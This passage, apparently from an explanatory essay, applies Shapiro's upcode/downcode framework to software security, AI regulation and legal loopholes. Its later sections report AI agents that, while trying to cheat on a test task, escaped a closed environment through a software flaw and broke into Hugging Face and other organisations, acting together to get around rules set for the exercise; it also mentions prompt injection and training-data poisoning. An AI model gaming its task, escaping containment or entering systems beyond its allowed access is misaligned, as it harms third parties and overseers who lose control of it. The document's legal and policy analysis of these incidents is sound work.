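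Lippard accepts the proof in his *Book Review* but denies that it shows much about security. A tool can still find many flaws, and engineers can still remove whole classes of flaw, for example by using a programming language that automatically checks the length of every input. They can also build specialised systems and prove that these have particular security properties. Checker has to give the right answer about every possible program, including ones like Spoiler that were written to defeat it, but a practical tool may answer "don't know", and the programmer can then rewrite the code until the tool can approve it.

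Lippard also recommends langsec, a field of research whose lessons include avoiding general-purpose computation where a task doesn't need it. For example, a program that accepts only dates can use a format so simple that the program can always decide whether an input is valid. This gives attackers fewer places to exploit duality, although computers in general still have it.

Shapiro describes a team that built a secure operating system for VAX computers in a locked room inside a secured laboratory, aiming for A1, the highest security rating the American government offered. The work took a decade, and the manufacturer cancelled the project in March 1990 while customers were still testing the system. Lippard replies that Honeywell's SCOMP had already earned an A1 rating in 1985, and that its operating system later ran several military-grade communications gateways. An A1 rating required formal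 verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. The proof covered the system's design, so it didn't guarantee that every line of code was correct or that nobody would give away a password.

Lippard's argument is stronger. Turing's proof rules out a perfect checker, but a company can still choose between a better tool and a better policy. The proof doesn't favour upcode either, because if brains are computing devices, as Shapiro believes, a human inspector faces the same limit as Checker. The cancelled VAX project supports Shapiro better than the proof does, because it suggests that a secure system can take so long to build that its manufacturer stops funding it.

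### Finding flaws and fixing them

Lippard wrote in June 2026 that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could find flaws that human reviewers miss and make formal verification more affordable. The first is already happening, since AI companies have reported flaws that their models found in other people's software.

This counts against using Turing's proof to play down technical tools, because a tool that finds many flaws is valuable even if no tool can find them all. But finding a flaw doesn't make the software secure. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair, and test that the repair breaks nothing else. Users then have to install it. Until they do, a published flaw may help attackers more than defenders.

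If repairs fall behind discoveries, the cause may be technical or institutional. Some flaws are hard to repair, however much time and money a team has. But many maintainers of free software are volunteers, with no budget for handling a sudden flood of reports and no legal duty to handle them. A company with paying customers can hire staff to write repairs, but it may not do so unless the law or its customers give it a reason.

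The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may test whether changing the rules can do more than repairing the code. From December 2027, companies that sell software in the EU will have to deal with flaws without delay or risk a fine, while volunteers who give their software away will have no such duty. If the companies keep up with reported flaws and the volunteers fall behind, the cause is probably a lack of money and obligation, as Shapiro would expect. If both fall behind, the engineering is probably the harder problem, and fines will do little until there are better repair tools.

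## Does the distinction help in regulating AI?

Shapiro told Syed in 2023 that AI can be an attacker, a defender or a target in computer security. As an attacker, it makes people easier to trick. His example was "god bots", chatbots that claim to tell users what God or Jesus would say. Such a bot might tell users that God wants them to send someone cryptocurrency. As a defender, AI has helped protect networks from intruders for over a decade. Attackers can also target AI itself by corrupting a model's training data or slipping instructions into the text it processes.

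He also expected AI to make careless handling of data worse. Companies collect personal information partly to train models, and he thought only liability would make them look after it. His proposal applied to companies that lose people's data and didn't cover harm that a company's model does to a stranger.

A computer science paper that Shapiro co-wrote is closer to that question. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) argued that whoever profits from deploying an automated decision-maker should bear the costs of its harms, much as an employer is usually responsible for an employee's actions.

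Shapiro advised the chief AI officer of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, on AI ethics from 2024 to 2025, according to TalksOnLaw's *Law as Code* (2026). He doesn't appear to have published anything that sorts AI rules into upcode and downcode, so applying the terms to AI regulation extends his framework.

### From software makers to AI developers

Shapiro claims that people who write software respond to rules and incentives. AI developers presumably do too when they choose what data to train a model on, which behaviour to reward, how long to test and when to release. A developer who would have to pay for harm has a reason to test for longer, and one who must publish test results has a reason to care how those results look. If the law forbids release before certain tests, a manager can't skip them to meet a deadline.

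The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the makers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them and to publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the maker up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

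In Shapiro's terms, the act is upcode for the people who make a new kind of downcode. Like California's law on default passwords, it sets conditions that manufacturers must meet to sell in a large market. But California could name the feature it wanted, and anyone can check whether a camera has its own password. The act's duty to reduce serious risks doesn't specify how safe a model has to be or how an inspector would find out. The Commission's powers are only four months old, so it is too early to tell whether they change what developers train.

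### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Shapiro developed his framework for programs that people write. When a firm's release bonus leads a programmer to omit a length check, an engineer can later point to where the check should be. An engineer can't do this with a trained model, because its developers write the program that trains it, but its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell argued in *When Code Isn't Law* (2025) that regulators therefore can't audit these systems directly against a rule.

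Upcode still shapes the result, but less precisely. A company may do everything the rules require and still produce a model that misbehaves in a situation its testers never tried. A fine can make the company try harder, but the company may still not know what to fix. Liability has the same weakness when nobody knows how to find a software flaw, but with trained models this is the normal case.

The paper Shapiro co-wrote with Judson and colleagues offers a partial answer, a tool for investigating why a program acted as it did. In the paper's example, a self-driving car enters a junction without the right of way because another car is signalling a turn, but the other car goes straight on and they collide. The self-driving car may have been driving reasonably or recklessly, or someone may have designed it to cause crashes, perhaps for insurance fraud. The tool translates the car's program into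 logic so that an investigator can ask what the car would have done in other circumstances, and two such questions are enough to tell the three explanations apart.

| Explanation | Could a different signal have made the car stay where it was? | If it had arrived first and the other car wasn't signalling, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Reckless | No | No |
| Designed to cause crashes | No | Yes |

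Waiting is the suspicious answer because it could lure the other car into the junction.

The tool's answers cover every situation that fits the question, not just a sample of test runs. But Judson and colleagues tried it on a simulated car and a decision tree, both far smaller than a large language model, and they acknowledge that the method needs far more computation than ordinary testing. An investigator can rerun a language model with the details of a case changed, but that gives evidence about the cases tried without proving how the model would behave in others.

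This is a reason to regulate companies' practices, such as how they test and contain a model, because an inspector can check them. It is also a reason to expect less from such rules than from a ban on default passwords.

### Instructions for people and machines

A language model blurs Shapiro's boundary at the fingertips because it takes instructions in ordinary English. If a company writes, "Do not enter any system outside the test," an engineer can set up the network accordingly, and the company can also give the sentence to the model. Anthropic goes further with the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Staff and customers can read it as a statement of policy, and the company also uses it to train the models.

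An instruction to a model is more like a company rule against sharing passwords than like a login page, because a model may fail to follow its instructions, whereas a conventional program executes its code as written. It would therefore be misleading to say that the instruction becomes downcode as soon as a computer processes it. The distinction between regulative norms, which someone can break, and constitutive norms, which determine what is possible, is a better guide here than whether the instruction lies above or below the fingertips. A regulator who asks how a company keeps a model inside a test should not accept "we told it to stay there" as an answer.

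Attackers can also exploit ordinary language. A model receives its owner's instructions and the web page it is reading as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide a command in the page. Shapiro mentioned this technique, called prompt injection, to Syed. It resembles what Shapiro calls duality, since the machine again treats data as instructions. A length check will stop an overlong input, but no equally simple check identifies a sentence that a model should read but not obey.

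### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as AI agents, meaning they could use tools to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on their assigned task, according to Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026).

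OpenAI used downcode to contain the models. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that OpenAI had cut the environment off from the internet except for one link through another company's software, and that the models found a flaw in that software. An engineer could fix the flaw or remove the link.

Company policy was upcode. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability. Somebody therefore approved the combination of a capable model, weakened safeguards and a path to the outside, and no outside body had to review the decision. Klonick's explanation is close to Shapiro's, although it doesn't use his terms. Klonick treats OpenAI as an ordinary firm that cut corners, and calls for mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal testing, and liability for harm to third parties.

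Klonick is right that the testing policy was the company's choice, but the summary that "someone left the door open" is a little too simple. The flaw was previously unknown, and a weaker model might have stayed inside the same environment. A testing policy that was adequate for last year's models can become dangerous as models become more capable, even if the policy stays the same.

Written rules did not contain the agents either. Lepore (2026), in *Is A.I. Above the Law?*, writes that the agents acted together to get around the rules people had set for the exercise. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It had told those models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test environments connected, and the network settings determined what the models could reach.

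Anthropic's review also supports a duty to report incidents. The company began the review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusions on their own. A rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would not have covered these intrusions. The EU's AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Klonick notes that most existing and proposed AI rules don't apply to what companies do with models internally.

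The oldest piece of upcode in the case is the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, under which a jury convicted Robert Morris. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors have to prove the defendant intended the unauthorised access. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the act as it stands. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

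Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prosecutor could use a provision of the act that punishes recklessly causing damage, and argue that OpenAI was reckless to test such models with reduced safeguards and a link to the outside. They cite Morris's conviction, because his worm spread without further direction from him. However, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the provision still requires that the person intentionally gained access without authorisation. Morris's case is a good precedent for unintended damage but a poor one for unintended access, because he meant his worm to enter other people's machines and was wrong about what it would do there. OpenAI, by its own account, didn't mean its models to leave the test at all.

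Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, replies that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it didn't know what its models could do. This is a strong argument that the next company to have such an incident will have been careless, but a weaker argument about intent, since a company can know that something may happen without wanting it to.

Judson and colleagues had proposed judging a machine's intent as courts judge a person's, by whether its conduct was consistent with a purpose. By that test, the agents' entry into Hugging Face looks deliberate. But the researchers left open how much a machine's apparent intent should count when it is clear from the records that the people in charge of it intended something else, which is the situation OpenAI says it was in.

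Civil liability can avoid the problem, because a legislature can make a company pay without proof that anyone meant harm. Weil (2026) argues that liability could rein in rogue AI agents but that current law falls short. Even the EU's new product liability rules would not help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under them.

Shapiro's terms help separate the flawed link from the decision to rely on it. But they group the testing policy with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, although a manager can change the policy in an afternoon and only Congress can amend the Act. Lippard's complaint that two layers are too few therefore applies to AI as well.

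### Law as code

Anyone who relies on rules to control AI has to consider flaws in the rules. In his recent work, Shapiro treats legal codes as something like programming languages. *Scott Shapiro Interview*, a set of course notes for lawyers, reports his view that AI can help people find out what the law requires, but it can also help them comply with the text of a law while getting a result that lawmakers meant to prevent. He calls the second use hacking.

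Shapiro's example is the clothing company J.Crew, which used permissions in its loan agreement to move valuable trademarks beyond its lenders' reach. The lenders had agreed to the wording without foreseeing what it allowed. Lawyers have always searched contracts for such loopholes, but he expects AI to let people search contracts, regulations and statutes on a much larger scale.

Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who used language models to look for loopholes in German law and found "a substantial number", none of which, to their knowledge, had been recorded before. They also observe that courts deal with most such exploits through interpretation. This is an important difference between upcode and downcode, since a judge can refuse to read a statute in a way that defeats its purpose, whereas a computer will execute an attacker's overlong input however obvious the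 trick.

There is also good evidence that AI can help people comply. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had language models turn American tax forms into programs, with one small function for each box on the form. They ran the programs on sample returns and had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong answer. With GPT-6, this method got all 51 new returns right. The best model without such a program got 66 per cent right. A simpler repair method did equally well with GPT-6, so the main gain probably came from turning the forms into code. Tax forms are a favourable case, however, because officials have already broken the law down into steps that ordinary taxpayers can follow.

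Shapiro has co-founded a company that uses a related method. It translates the rules on employee benefit plans into formal logic and uses a theorem prover to work out what follows from them. He therefore has a commercial interest in the idea, but he thinks it would be a mistake to treat constitutional law, negligence or due process in the same way. Such concepts are open-textured, meaning that no list of conditions settles when they apply, and translating them into logic would make them look more precise than they are.

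In *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026), a column for the website Lawfare, Shapiro traces his interest to a Yale class on the tools that computer scientists use to verify software. He recalls that device drivers had often crashed Windows, and that Microsoft used one of these tools to catch faults in them before they shipped. In this example a technical tool removed flaws from downcode, which is striking because Shapiro is a critic of solutionism and had told Syed that fixing the downcode comes too late to make people more secure.

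Shapiro's limit also creates a dilemma for people who write AI rules, though he has not drawn this conclusion. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress unveiled the day after OpenAI's disclosure, would apply to companies with $500 million in AI revenue and to models trained on at least $100 million worth of computing. Thresholds like these are easy to program into a compliance tool, but they are also easy to search for loopholes, such as moving revenue to another company or splitting one training run into two. A duty to take reasonable care would be harder to evade, because a court could consider what the company was doing and not just its accounting, but honest developers would have much less idea how to comply.
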